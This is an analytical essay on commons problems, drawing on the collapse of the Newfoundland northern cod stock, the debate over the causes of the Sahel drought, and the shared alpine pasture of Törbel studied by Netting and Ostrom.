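The scientists who advised on quotas in the 1980s relied partly on commercial trawlers' catch rates, the amount of fish caught per unit of effort. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, the catch rate is a reliable proxy for the stock because it equals catchability times the stock, so if the stock halves, the catch rate halves too.

This works only if catchability stays the same, and off Newfoundland it did not. Research vessels trawl at places chosen to represent the whole area, while commercial crews go where the fish are. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings's 1996 review, compared the research hauls over time:

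| Size of research haul | Share of hauls in 1981 | Share of hauls in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |

Hauls of more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% of the total until 1992, then stopped. A skipper who knew how to find the dense shoals could therefore keep filling his nets while cod disappeared from the surrounding water.

Cold water may have crowded the cod together. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) found that the fish had shifted south, where commercial and research survey catches improved while the stock as a whole declined. They attributed the shift to climate, changes in capelin and the effects of long years of fishing on the cod's behaviour. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) noted that the coldest water was patchy and left vast areas where cod could live, but that it could have concentrated the fish and made them easier to catch.

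Suppose that in the model the stock falls from 60 to 20 but crowding raises catchability from 0.01 to 0.03. The fleet's 16 units of effort still bring in 9.6, so the decline doesn't appear in the logbooks. But the fleet now takes 48% of the stock each year instead of 16%. Even in normal water the stock can grow by at most 40% a year, so the effort that used to be ideal will now wipe it out. Falling profits won't stop the fleet in time, because fishing still makes money until the stock is below 7.

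If this is what happened, the cold did much of its damage by causing more cod to be caught, and it makes little sense to divide the deaths between cold and fishing. The catch rate's failure as a measure of the stock also resembles Goodhart's law, although nobody rewarded crews for the statistic itself. They kept it high because they made their living from good catches.

### Was it still a commons problem after 1977?

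Before 1977 the fishery was close to open access, and each fleet had the same reason to take more as Hardin's herders. Afterwards the Canadian government set everyone's catch limits on most of the grounds. It could in principle have chosen the benchmark, so the continued overfishing needs a different explanation from Hardin's.

The stock collapsed partly because the government overestimated how many cod there were. Rice dates the first warnings to the stock assessments of 1985 and 1986. Offshore catches were soaring, while inshore crews, who waited in small boats for the cod to come to the coast, were having some of their worst summers in a generation. In hindsight the inshore catches were better evidence of the size of the stock, because inshore crews could not follow the shoals. Scientists could not explain the discrepancy, the dispute became political, and the government appointed a review.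 By 1990 the scientists were more certain that the stock was declining. The quota was 266,000 tonnes in 1988 and still more than 180,000 in 1992, when the whole breeding stock was estimated at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes.

A quota in tonnes is also riskier than a limit on effort. In the model, a quota of 9.6 is ideal in normal water, with the stock at 60. If cold water halves the growth rate, the stock can never grow by more than 5 a year. If the government then leaves the quota at 9.6 and the fleet manages to fill it, the stock will be gone in about ten and a half years. The decline is fastest at the end, as it was off Newfoundland. With effort held at 16 instead, the fleet would catch less as the fish became scarcer, and the stock would settle at 20.

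This complicates a much-quoted estimate by the fisheries scientist Rebecca Schijns and colleagues. They modelled 500 years of catches and concluded that if managers had held the catch at about 200,000 tonnes in the 1980s, crews could still be taking that much today. Yet the last quota before the closure was below 200,000 tonnes and was still far too high for the remaining stock. Managers would have had to limit the catch while the stock was still large, and they might still have needed to cut the quota when the water turned cold.

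Politics made it harder to cut quotas. Rose, who once worked for the department, told Canadian Geographic (*The cod delusion*, 2022) that there is "almost always great political pressure to keep increasing quotas". Chisholm, in a graduate report at Memorial University, argues that weak science left room for the government to pursue its economic and political aims. A minister who cuts a quota because of an uncertain estimate puts people out of work at once, and the benefit comes years later.

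*Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by Probe International, a group that favours property rights, argues that the collapse would probably never have happened if fishing companies and communities had owned permanent, exclusive rights to the fish. Owners would have had a stronger reason than ministers to think about later years. But they would still have needed to know how many fish there were, and the same catch rates could have misled them too.

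The commons problem partly remained. Crews who shared a quota could still gain by discarding small fish or underreporting their catch. Each fleet could gain by lobbying for a higher total quota, since the others would bear part of the damage. Nobody has measured how much these incentives added to the overfishing. The available evidence suggests that the period after 1977 was more like a single manager with poor information and strong reasons to believe good news than like Hardin's pasture.

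Snow crab thrived after the cod collapsed, so not everyone lost permanently. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that the province sold $708 million of snow crab in 2025, compared with $62 million of northern cod. Crews with crab licences may be better off than they would have been with a healthy cod stock. But the fish plant in Port Union employed about 1,000 people before the closure and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp.

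### The slow recovery

When Crosbie closed the fishery, his department published a graph in which the breeding stock grew about tenfold by 1994, which would have required it to more than triple every year. Even with a growth rate of 0.4 and no fishing, the stock in the model would only about double in two years. Hutchings reports that scientists strongly criticised the forecast at a meeting in Ottawa before the announcement, but were told it was too late to change because the minister already had the graph.

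Stopping most of the fishing was not enough for the stock to recover under the conditions after 1992. People sometimes cite this as proof that fishing was never the main problem, but a badly depleted stock recovers slowly whatever depleted it, so the lack of recovery does not show what caused the collapse. In the model, a stock of 1 needs between 11 and 12 years without fishing to reach 50 in normal water, and 23 years in cold water.

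Fishing did not stop completely either. Hutchings put the death rate from fishing at 0.15 to 0.35 during a limited fishery between 1998 and 2002. If cold water holds growth to 20% a year, a rate of 0.15 removes most of that growth and a rate of 0.35 shrinks the stock. But since 2004 the department's estimates of the rate have been below 0.05. Rose thinks the department overestimates the stock. He put it at about 310,000 tonnes in 2015, when the official figure was 500,000. Even on his figure, the reported catch of about 10,000 tonnes in 2016 was only 3% of the stock. Fishing on that scale is unlikely to have been the main obstacle by then, although Rose and Walters argue that it still slowed the recovery.

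The timing of the recovery is better evidence for climate. The stock grew during warm years that peaked in the early 2010s and stalled around a short, intense cold phase from 2014 to 2017. Cyr also warns that the warm 1950s and 1960s were exceptional, so catches from those decades are a poor guide to what the sea can provide now. But some of today's natural deaths may be a delayed result of fishing. Hutchings argued that long overfishing had changed the balance between cod and their predators in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, and that this almost certainly held back the cod there.

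The stock has since grown again, to an estimated 542,000 tonnes of breeding fish at the start of 2026, from 338,000 two years earlier. The department now considers it healthy, with a probability of 70%. Part of the improvement in its status comes from a change in the standard. From 2010, the department treated the stock as being in serious danger below 851,000 tonnes, the average of the 1980s, and by that standard it would still be in danger. In 2023 the department adopted a method that sets the danger line at 40% of the stock that would give the largest lasting catch, and the healthy line at 80%. The 2026 figures imply a danger line of about 238,000 tonnes.

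Rice defends the change by arguing that the sea can no longer support the old numbers, whatever the fleets do. The coordinated benchmark also takes outside conditions as given. Lowering the standard is fair only to the extent that fishing did not cause those conditions, because a lower standard would also hide any lasting damage from fishing. The 2026 assessment acknowledges that the stock's official status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish alone would justify.

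In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, which it described as a total harvest rate of 12% (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the total catch at more than 65,000 tonnes, including foreign fleets and people fishing for their own food. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had asked the government to keep the total at 42,867 tonnes. The department's projections show a 36% chance that the stock shrinks by 2029 at that level, compared with 44% at 64,301 tonnes. The larger catch also carries a 5% chance of the stock falling below the new danger line.

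These projections assume that capelin remain about as plentiful as in 2024–26, and they rest on incomplete data. Nobody directly measures the recreational catch, and the 2025 survey was incomplete. The department also left out its data from tagged fish since 2020 because crews were returning fewer tags than it expected from the reported catches, and it does not yet know why.

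## The Sahel drought, first blamed on herders and then traced to the oceans

Some scientists argued that herders had caused the drought in the Sahel, the belt of dry grassland along the southern edge of the Sahara, from Senegal to the Red Sea. Nearly all its rain falls in three or four summer months, and many of its people live by moving their animals to wherever the grass is growing.

After two unusually wet decades, the rains began to fail in 1968. Annual rainfall at Gao in Mali averages 263 millimetres, but Boudet's *Mali* records a fall from 256 millimetres in 1968 to 144 in 1973. The dry years continued through the 1980s. *Sahel Drought*, an essay from GFDL, a US government climate laboratory, puts the drop in rainfall over most of the region at more than 30% compared with the 1950s. *Desertification, Drought, and Surface Vegetation* (Nicholson, Tucker and Ba, 1998) repeats reports that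 40 to 50% of the livestock died in the early 1970s. Estimates of human deaths over the two dry decades range from more than 100,000, in *Climate Change is Greening the Sahel?* by IRI, a climate institute at Columbia University, to more than a million, in *The Great Drying of Africa* by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

### How bare ground might stop the rain

In 1975 the American meteorologist Jule Charney proposed that overgrazing could start a self-sustaining drought. His argument depends on albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Pale, dry soil has a higher albedo than grass, so when animals strip the grass, the ground absorbs less heat and passes less to the air. The air above then loses more heat to space than it gains. Air flows in at high altitude to make up the difference, then sinks and warms as it is compressed, which stops clouds from forming. Less rain falls,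 so fewer plants grow and more soil lies bare, which raises the albedo further.

Fewer clouds also let more sunshine reach the ground, but they radiate less heat down to it. Charney, Quirk and colleagues (1977), in *A comparative study of the effects of albedo change on drought*, found that the loss of heat from the clouds is greater than the gain from sunshine.

The first tests used pairs of climate simulations that differed only in albedo. Raising it from 14% to 35% moved the tropical rain belt several degrees south and cut the Sahel's rainy-season rainfall by about 40%. Charney, Stone and Quirk concluded in *Drought in the Sahara* (1975) that a loss of plants could "initiate or perpetuate a drought". Dry years also kill grass, so the cycle could just as well perpetuate a drought that something else had initiated.

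### The commons model joins in

Hardin's argument about shared grazing could explain why herders would ruin the pasture they depended on. He used the Sahel as an example in his Econlib article, which describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in a bare landscape. The patch was a fenced ranch divided into five sections, whose owners grazed one section a year and rested the others. Outside the fence, nomads' herds had eaten almost everything. Since much the same rain must have fallen on both sides, the photographs are fair evidence that grazing had removed the grass, but they don't show whether it had stopped the rain.

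Anthony Picardi, an engineering student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the commons model into a computer simulation of the Tahoua region of Niger for his doctoral thesis, *A systems analysis of pastoralism in the West African Sahel* (1975). In the simulation, each season's grass depends on the rain, the number of animals and the state of the soil. Once the herds eat more than the land can sustain, the soil deteriorates, and it recovers much more slowly than it declines. Poorer soil can sustain even less grazing, so a herd that stays the same size does more damage each year.

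Picardi ran his model from 1920 onwards using the recorded rainfall. According to Sanderson (1992), in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions*, the drought determined only when the herds crashed. Droughts of similar severity had struck twice before in the century, and if the herds had survived this one, they would have crashed in the next. In 1976 Picardi and his supervisor, W. W. Seifert, published "A tragedy of the commons in the Sahel".

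In the model, higher cattle prices, taxes on animals and shorter stays in the Sahel all ended in degraded land and starvation, because the pasture was still under open access. Only direct control of herd sizes had a chance of working, and Picardi thought this would probably require an outside authority. Even then, matching the herds to the pasture every year sometimes meant slaughtering so many animals that people starved. Picardi later recalled that the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for the work, did not want it published. He suspected that the agency had hoped for a quick technical fix.

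Governments and aid agencies nevertheless acted on the same diagnosis. *Misunderstandings of Sahelian land use ecology* (Turner) describes programmes to cull herds and divide common pastures into private holdings. Sahelian governments also cited overgrazing as a reason to settle people in villages and restrict their movements. Range experts tended to recommend smaller herds whatever had damaged a pasture, since nobody could control the rain. In 1977 a United Nations conference in Nairobi on desertification led to an international plan of action. *A climate model-based review of drought in the Sahel* (Giannini, Biasutti and Verstraete, 2008) suggests that policymakers liked the idea of a man-made desert partly because it made the problem look solvable.

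The case against the herders thus combined two independent claims. Charney tried to explain why the rain failed, while Picardi treated rainfall as an outside cause and used a model to try to explain why the herds and pastures collapsed.

### Seventy years of weather without overgrazing

In 1986 Chris Folland, Tim Palmer and David Parker of the UK Meteorological Office compared sea temperatures around the world in wet and dry Sahel years. When they put the difference into a climate model, the model produced a drought. This was strong evidence that sea temperatures could cause drought there, but early experiments like this covered only selected or idealised years.

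By 2003 computers were fast enough for a stricter test. Alessandra Giannini, R. Saravanan and Ping Chang ran a NASA model of the atmosphere in which only the sea temperatures, taken from observations for 1930 to 2000, changed from year to year. Carbon dioxide stayed constant, and plant cover followed the same seasonal cycle every year. They averaged nine runs, each started from different weather, to cancel out most of the random variation. The averaged Sahel rainfall followed the real record from the wet 1950s to the dry 1970s and 1980s, with a correlation of 0.60.

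This is a counterfactual test, because nobody in the simulation could strip the land. If the drought had needed overgrazing, it should not have appeared. Two further experiments separated the sea from the land. The last column converts their results into the typical size of the swings in rainfall, with the main runs set at 100:

| Sea temperatures | Soil moisture | Size of rainfall swings |
|---|---|---|
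| As observed | Responds to rain | 100 |
| Same cycle every year | Responds to rain | 50 |
| As observed | Does not respond | 77 |

With the land's response switched off, the sequence of wet and dry decades was nearly the same, but the swings were smaller. The land therefore enlarged the ocean's effect by about 30%, which corresponds to a *b* of a little over 0.2 in the earlier formula. Here the reaction comes from the soil rather than from people. Dry soil gives off less moisture, so less rain falls, and this happens whether or not animals graze there.

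Changes in plant cover may add to the oceans' effect. Most climate models get the timing of the drought right but make it too mild, so a weak version of Charney's cycle may have contributed, but it cannot have been as strong as the first simulations suggested. *Surface albedo and the Sahel drought* found that dry-season albedo in parts of the Sahel fell from nearly 0.30 in 1973 to about 0.20 in 1979, as plants grew back. If rainfall responds in proportion to albedo, a change of 0.10 would alter rainfall by about 19%, and the drought itself caused some of the albedo change. The recovery is also evidence against the idea that bare ground kept plants from returning.

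GFDL ran a different model ten times with observed sea temperatures, starting at the beginning of the century, and again got a close match. The longer period matters because rainfall rose until the 1950s before it fell, and cumulative land damage from growing herds and populations could hardly explain the rise.

Satellite pictures have also cast doubt on the idea that the desert was advancing. A well-known survey found that the Sahara moved 90 to 100 kilometres south in western Sudan between 1958 and 1975, but rainfall in the Sahel fell by nearly half in those years. Nicholson and colleagues followed the desert's edge from 1980 to 1995 and found that it moved back and forth with the rain, with no steady advance. Their data begin too late to show what happened in the 1960s.

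The oceans affect rainfall in the Sahel in at least two ways. Tropical rain belts shift towards the warmer hemisphere, and during the drought the northern oceans were cool compared with the southern ones. *A unifying view of climate change in the Sahel* (Giannini, Salack and colleagues, 2013) emphasises the contrast between the North Atlantic and the tropical seas as a whole. Warm tropical seas heat the upper air throughout the tropics, so air near the ground must be warmer or moister to rise and form storm clouds. Winds from the North Atlantic can bring that moisture, but they carry less of it when the ocean is cool.

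### Why so many animals died

The ocean experiments refute the claim that herders caused the drought. But they don't show why nearly half the livestock died, because the same drought kills more animals when more of them compete for the grass.

Picardi had examined this by simulating the preceding decades without the new wells, veterinary care and public health measures. In the simulation, herds and population grew more slowly, the land deteriorated less, and fewer people died when the drought came. The wells gave cattle water, which opened more land to grazing and let herds stay longer, but they did nothing for the surrounding grass. *Water and Inappropriate Technology* (Glantz, 1976) likewise treated deep wells in the Sahel as a misjudged technology.

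The weakest part of Picardi's model is its assumption that grazing does lasting damage to the soil. Most Sahelian grasses live only three weeks to three months and drop their seeds quickly, so animals that arrive afterwards eat little more than dead stalks. Turner reports that in clipping experiments, which imitate grazing, the plants' growth fell significantly only when researchers cut them severely throughout the rainy season. If most pasture recovers from grazing, the herds of the 1960s were not wearing the land out a little more each year, and a crash was not inevitable in the way the model implied.

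Crowding can still kill animals even when it does no lasting damage to the land. Suppose a failed rainy season leaves enough grass to keep 40 animals alive until the next rains. A hundred animals will finish it in two-fifths of the time, and many more than 60 may starve. If the herders decided together, they would sell or slaughter 60 immediately. But if a herder who owns ten of the hundred sells one, he leaves its grass to the other 99, and 90 of those belong to other herders.

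A herder who sells an animal during a drought may get very little for it, because everyone else is short of money and selling too. Animals that survive will be scarce and valuable later, which is another reason to hold on to them. *On the overgrazing problem* (1989) conjectures that severe overgrazing in the Sahel happens mainly in droughts, when herders are under pressure to keep their animals but ought to sell them as fast as possible. In the model in *The Tragedy of the Commons, Livestock Cycles, and Sustainability*, droughts set off cycles in herd sizes, and the herders' effects on one another make those cycles larger, even though every herder is fully rational. This amplification would have occurred in the Sahel even if the herders had no effect on the rain.

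The number of animals may matter less than where they are. Many herders practised transhumance, a seasonal migration that took the herds north in the rains and south when the northern pools dried up. Each pasture was grazed heavily for a short time and then rested. The migration has become less common as farms have spread across the routes, fighting and banditry have made the north dangerous, and livestock have passed to richer owners who hire poor herders. More animals now spend the whole year near villages, and Turner finds the clearest damage there.

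Turner concludes that the commons model's relevance to the Sahel is therefore suspect. It seems more accurate to say that the model applies on a smaller scale, to crowded village pastures. But Turner's evidence is a serious objection to the policies that followed from the model. Restricting movement keeps animals on the same land through the growing season, when grazing does most harm, and even reducing herds can leave more of the remaining animals crowded around market towns. Policies meant to protect the pastures may have caused some of the damage that officials blamed on the pastures being open.

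Herders could probably have saved many more animals during the drought years by agreeing on when to sell and where to graze, but nobody has measured how many.

### Pollution from far away

A herder in Niger has no more control over the temperature of the North Atlantic than over the rain, but humanity's combined emissions partly determine it. Burning coal releases sulphur, which forms tiny airborne particles, called aerosols, that reflect sunlight. After the Second World War, aerosols from Europe and North America cooled the North Atlantic while greenhouse gases were beginning to warm the tropical seas. Both changes tend to dry the Sahel.

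Wane, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *An imminent return to drought in the western Sahel?*, describe the current consensus as a middle position. The oceans were the dominant cause of the drought, and their temperatures changed partly because of emissions and partly through natural fluctuations. The researchers measured how much of the variation in rainfall came from the whole Sahel turning wet or dry together. The share was 30% in simulations without changing emissions, 50% in the real record and 76% in the average of simulations with historical emissions and other outside influences such as volcanic eruptions. So Sahel-wide droughts can occur naturally, and emissions probably made these region-wide swings in rainfall stronger. Averaging many simulations removes most of the natural variation, so the 76% is not the share of the drought that emissions caused.

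Nnamchi and Fiedler (2026), in *Anthropogenic aerosols override greenhouse gases in Sahel climate change*, give aerosols a larger role. In their simulations, aerosols were the main driver of both the drought and the later return of the rain, and their effect was 3.5 to 5.3 times that of greenhouse gases. That ratio compares only the two kinds of emission, so it does not show how much of the drought either one caused.

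There is no reliable figure for that share yet. *Anthropogenic aerosols dominate forced multidecadal Sahel precipitation change* found that emissions produce a decline and recovery at about the right time, but considerably smaller than the real ones. Herman, Biasutti and Kushnir, in *Drivers of Low-Frequency Sahel Precipitation Variability*, report that two generations of climate models grossly underestimate the slow swings in the region's rainfall. The models may respond too weakly to aerosols, or they may underestimate natural variation. It is hard to tell which because the effect of aerosols on rainfall looks very much like the main natural pattern (Marvel, Biasutti and Bonfils, 2020). In an older essay, GFDL considered natural variation the more plausible explanation for most of the change. Research since then has strengthened the case for aerosols but has not settled how large their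 effect is.

Rainfall has partly recovered since the mid-1980s. Nnamchi and Fiedler, in *When air pollution changed the rains of the Sahel*, credit clean-air laws in Europe and North America, which allowed the northern oceans to warm again. Giannini and colleagues' 2013 study of weather stations in Senegal, Burkina Faso and Niger found that the recovery came from heavier rain on wet days rather than more wet days, and IRI links the downpours to repeated floods.

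Counting the polluters as part of the group does not by itself make the drought a collective failure. Western countries gained from burning cheap coal while the Sahel suffered, much as villagers on a plain suffer when farmers clear the hills above them. But the smoke also harmed people who lived near the chimneys, and their governments eventually reduced it for their own citizens' sake. If those laws were worth their cost at home, passing them sooner would have benefited both the West and the Sahel. However, nobody in 1965 knew that the smoke affected the Sahel's rain, so nobody could have negotiated over it, and it makes little sense to count the polluters of that time as part of the group.

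Today's emitters know that their emissions can affect rainfall in the Sahel, but the people who live there may no longer all want the same thing from them. Wane and colleagues project that, under a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions, the North Atlantic will begin to lose its relative warmth around 2030. Senegal and western Mali would then turn abruptly drier, while the central and eastern Sahel would keep getting wetter.

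## The pastures of Törbel, a commons that was not ruined

Farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel have shared a summer pasture under written rules since 1483, and the land has stayed productive. Officials restricted herders in the Sahel partly because they assumed that people who share a pasture will ruin it. Törbel has about 600 people and lies on a steep, dry slope in the southern canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting first went there in 1970 and spent about a year and a half there over the next decade, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) made Törbel the first case study in *Governing the Commons*, and in 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics.

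### Who owned the alp

The summer pasture, or alp, lies above 2,000 metres and is free of snow for only a few months. It belonged to the village as a whole, along with the forests, waste land and paths, as *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (Netting, 1976) describes. Families owned their own hay meadows, grain fields, gardens and vineyards. On 1 February 1483, 22 residents signed an agreement to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the alp, and the existing landholders decided whether to admit newcomers.

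In 1517 the villagers wrote down a second limit, which barred any citizen from sending more cows to the alp than he could feed over the winter. Winter feed came from a family's own hay meadows, so the rule tied each family's share of the common grass to private land that the neighbours could see. It also stopped anyone from buying cattle in spring, fattening them on the alp and selling them in autumn. Villagers were still enforcing the rule in the 1970s.

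A local official, the *Gewalthaber*, fined anyone who sent too many cows, and he kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard to hide. A few hired herdsmen looked after all the cows together and made the cheese, and each family received a share in proportion to the number of cows it had sent. The cows therefore had to be counted as soon as they arrived, and a farmer who kept one out of the count would have got no cheese for it.

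The size of the fines is less clear. Netting calls them severe and Ostrom calls them substantial, but neither gives a sum. Ostrom also writes that fines in the long-lived commons she studied were "surprisingly low", and rarely more than a small fraction of what a person could gain by breaking the rules.

Netting thought that shared ownership suited the alp better than private plots. The best grass grew in different places at different times, so a small plot would often have been useless, and fences would have cost much of the profit. A few men could tend the whole village's cattle while everybody else made hay. He expected common ownership wherever land has low, unreliable yields per hectare, is hard to improve, is useful only in large tracts and needs a large group to maintain it. In Valais, 95% of alpine pasture was communal.

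### What a fine has to do

In the earlier example of ten herders, a second cow is worth 13 to its owner if the other nine keep only one each, and 4 if they all keep two. If the village limits everyone to one cow, an expected fine above 13 makes obeying the limit each herder's best choice, whatever the others do.

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the official catches every extra cow, a fine of 14 is enough, but if he catches only half, the fine must be more than 26. Because of the cheese count, Törbel could manage with a smaller fine than a village that had to search for hidden cattle. An expected fine below 4 would deter nobody, and one between 4 and 13 would deter some herders. At 10.5, for example, three herders would still gain from a second cow but a fourth would not. The resulting thirteen cows happen to earn the group as much as the pasture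 can yield.

If the fines really were a small fraction of the gain, something else must have held people back. Perhaps the villagers kept to the rule because they expected to share the alp for the rest of their lives. Suppose the other nine herders will keep the rule only as long as the tenth does. If he adds a cow, he gains 13 in the first summer. From then on everybody keeps two cows, and he earns 10 a year instead of 15. After three such summers, he has lost more than he gained in the first.

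Dietz and colleagues describe a similar argument by the economist C. Ford Runge, who thought that villagers whose families stay for generations face a coordination problem. Each is willing to limit his own herd if he is sure that the others will limit theirs. Trust then supports restraint, whereas among herders who meet only once it raises the reward for cheating. But general overgrazing is also an equilibrium, because a farmer who expects the others to ignore the rule has no reason to keep it, so he needs some way of knowing what they are doing.

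### Who watches and who punishes

Rules need people to enforce them, and enforcement creates a commons problem of its own. A herder who adds a second cow leaves each of his nine neighbours worse off by 1. If one neighbour would lose 2 through the trouble and quarrel of stopping him, that neighbour would lose more than he saved, although the nine together would save 9. Each would therefore rather leave it to someone else.

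Ostrom's answer begins with the point that good rules can make it very easy for people to monitor each other. In Törbel, the cheese count provided most of the monitoring. Netting adds that owners went up on Sundays to check on their cows, and would soon have noticed if the grass got poorer because the cows would have given less milk. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer is already there, waiting for the previous one to finish.

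Many villages also paid people to enforce the rules. In some Japanese villages, the men who patrolled the common forests kept the sake they collected from offenders. With a fine of 14, Törbel's official would earn 7 for reporting an extra cow. This invites bribery, because a bribe of 10 would leave both the owner and the official better off. Ostrom replies that the users could easily dismiss a guard, and that they kept watching the guards as well as one another.

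Her most original point is that watching the others gives the watcher useful information. A farmer who will keep the rules only if most others do needs to know whether they do. Even if he finds no cheating, he learns that nobody is taking advantage of him.

This could also explain the low fines. Even a small fine stops the offence, damages the offender's reputation and shows him that the village would probably catch others too. A heavy fine on a neighbour who has had a bad year might only make him resentful. Repeat offenders faced larger penalties, including banishment in some places.

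During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the forest rules, some by cutting oversized trees at night. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they believed the hardship would pass, and the agreement survived. In Shiwa, also in Japan, a severe drought made stealing water so tempting that people didn't trust even the guards, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended.

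Ostrom's account is better at explaining why a farmer would check his neighbour's cows than why he would confront the neighbour. Many players in the laboratory experiments with a shared pool were willing to pay to punish a cheat, and some people may likewise be willing to punish one even when they lose by it.

### Open access and common property

Unlike the pasture Hardin described, the alp at Törbel was not "open to all". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) argued that much of the confusion about shared resources came from treating open-access resources and common property as the same thing. Common property, which they call "communal property", belongs to a defined group that can exclude outsiders and set rules for its own members. Hardin proposed private ownership and government control as remedies, and overlooked this third one, which villages had used for centuries. Even the English commons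 that his readers often picture usually had limits on the number of animals.

Feeny and colleagues found that open access did tend to end as Hardin predicted, as it did for many whales and for the passenger pigeon. The other arrangements had a mixed record. A private owner can sometimes profit by destroying a resource. The Antarctic blue whale can probably sustain a catch of no more than 5% of its numbers a year, so an owner who could earn more than 5% elsewhere would make more money by killing them all and investing the proceeds. Government ownership can fail too. In 1957 Nepal nationalised its forests, including many that villages had controlled, to protect them. The villagers lost their reason to protect the trees, and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government began to experiment with giving control back.

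Successful rules for sharing a commons can develop within 15 years, as they did among fishing crews at Alanya in Turkey. Alarmed by crowding and quarrels, the crews spaced out their fishing sites, drew lots for starting positions and then rotated from site to site.

But keeping outsiders away is not enough, as Ostrom also stressed. The ten herders in the example are already a closed group. If anyone could bring a cow, newcomers would keep arriving until there were 24 cows, each yielding 1, for a total of 24. Closing the pasture to outsiders, with no herder able to keep more than two cows, raises the total to 100. Raising it to 150 needs a further rule that limits each herder to one cow.

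Feeny and colleagues also set a modest standard for success: whether users left enough of the resource for later generations. A pasture can meet this standard and still fall well short of the coordinated benchmark. If the twenty cows did no lasting harm to the grass, they could graze there indefinitely, but their owners would be a third poorer than with ten. Ostrom strongly doubted that the villagers she described had found the best possible rules. The alp's long survival is therefore good evidence that ruin is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that the village avoided waste.

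### Hardin's reply

Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that his "weightiest mistake" was leaving out the word "unmanaged", and that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. He still held that ruin was inevitable in an unmanaged commons, but now accepted that a managed one might succeed or fail depending on the details.

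He also wrote that every managed commons was either socialism or private enterprise. Törbel fits neither description well, since the cows were privately owned, but their owners shared the pasture and made its rules. The claim of inevitable ruin is still too strong, because a pasture with few users may come to no harm even without rules.

Much of Hardin's argument survives. Feeny and colleagues call it "insightful but incomplete" and say it requires open access, no restraints on behaviour, more demand than the resource can meet and users who cannot change the rules. Where these conditions hold, they expect much the same result as he did. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) quotes Ostrom's own statement that people who decide independently and anonymously, and think mainly of immediate gains, tend to take too much. Törbel also supports Hardin's view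 that conscience alone is not enough. Its fines were a form of the "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" that he recommended, although Feeny and colleagues think he had governments in mind.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the last condition. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, contrasts herders with the two accomplices in the prisoner's dilemma. The accomplices are in jail and cannot change the choices they face, but many people who share a pasture can meet and change the rules. It is harder to predict whether they will agree on good rules.

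### Eight principles and their tests

Ostrom compared Törbel with Japanese mountain villages and with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their particular rules had little in common, so she looked for more general features. She found seven in every case, and an eighth in the larger and more complex ones.

| Design principle | In Törbel |
|---|---|
| Clear limits to the resource and to who may use it | Only citizens could use the alp, and a list of 1507 named the common land |
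| Rules that suit local conditions, and duties that match benefits | Winter feed limited each herd, and owners of more cows usually owed more labour or fees |
| Users can help to change the rules | All citizens voted on the statutes |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | A local official enforced the limit on cows |
| Penalties depend on the offence | The official levied fines, but their scale is unknown |
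| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The village code of 1531 covered disputes |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Nobles, church and state largely left the alp to the village |
| In larger systems, several layers of organisation | The village belonged to a canton and a federal state |

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that a commons must meet every item on it to last. Later researchers tested her ideas on many more cases. Dietz and colleagues describe a database of about 50 irrigation systems and 50 inshore fisheries, which researchers later adapted to cover more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), Ostrom reports that Nepalese farmers who ran their own canals, built from mud, rock and sticks, got better harvests than farmers whose water came through concrete and iron works run by national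 agencies. This finding supports self-government in general more than any one principle, and part of the difference may arise because many government systems are larger.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás published the broadest review of the principles themselves, which covered 91 studies and found the principles well supported. They split three of the principles in two. For example, they separated clear membership from clear resource boundaries, since a village can know who its members are without knowing where its fishing ground ends. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Rules that suited local conditions and duties that matched benefits mattered in all three. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move around, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place.

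These tests rely mostly on case studies that other people wrote for other purposes. Researchers do not choose villages at random, so the results cannot show how often an ordinary commons succeeds. Even for alpine pastures, which scholars often cite, there is very little empirical material, according to *Communal alpine pastures* (2019). The five pastures it examined were organised in very different ways.

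### Would the alp have survived anyway?

Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted while others had failed, which makes it hard to tell why they survived. Finding monitors in nine out of ten surviving commons would be evidence for monitoring only if a smaller share of the failed ones had them. The Japanese evidence has a similar weakness. The political scientist Margaret McKean found no commons there that suffered ecological destruction "while it was still a commons". But many villages had sold or divided their common land, and a search limited to surviving commons would miss any village that did so because sharing was not working. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) acknowledges that many communities fail to prevent overuse.

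Places where the rules differed or changed provide better evidence. Overgrazing is rare on Swiss alpine pastures, and Ostrom reports that it occurred where limits were too loose or where several villages used one pasture without common rules. Around James Bay in Canada, indigenous communities lost control of their hunting and fishing lands to outsiders and regained it at least twice after the start of the nineteenth century. Each time, shared management collapsed and then recovered. The James Bay case doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the outsiders brought more hunters as well as weaker rules.

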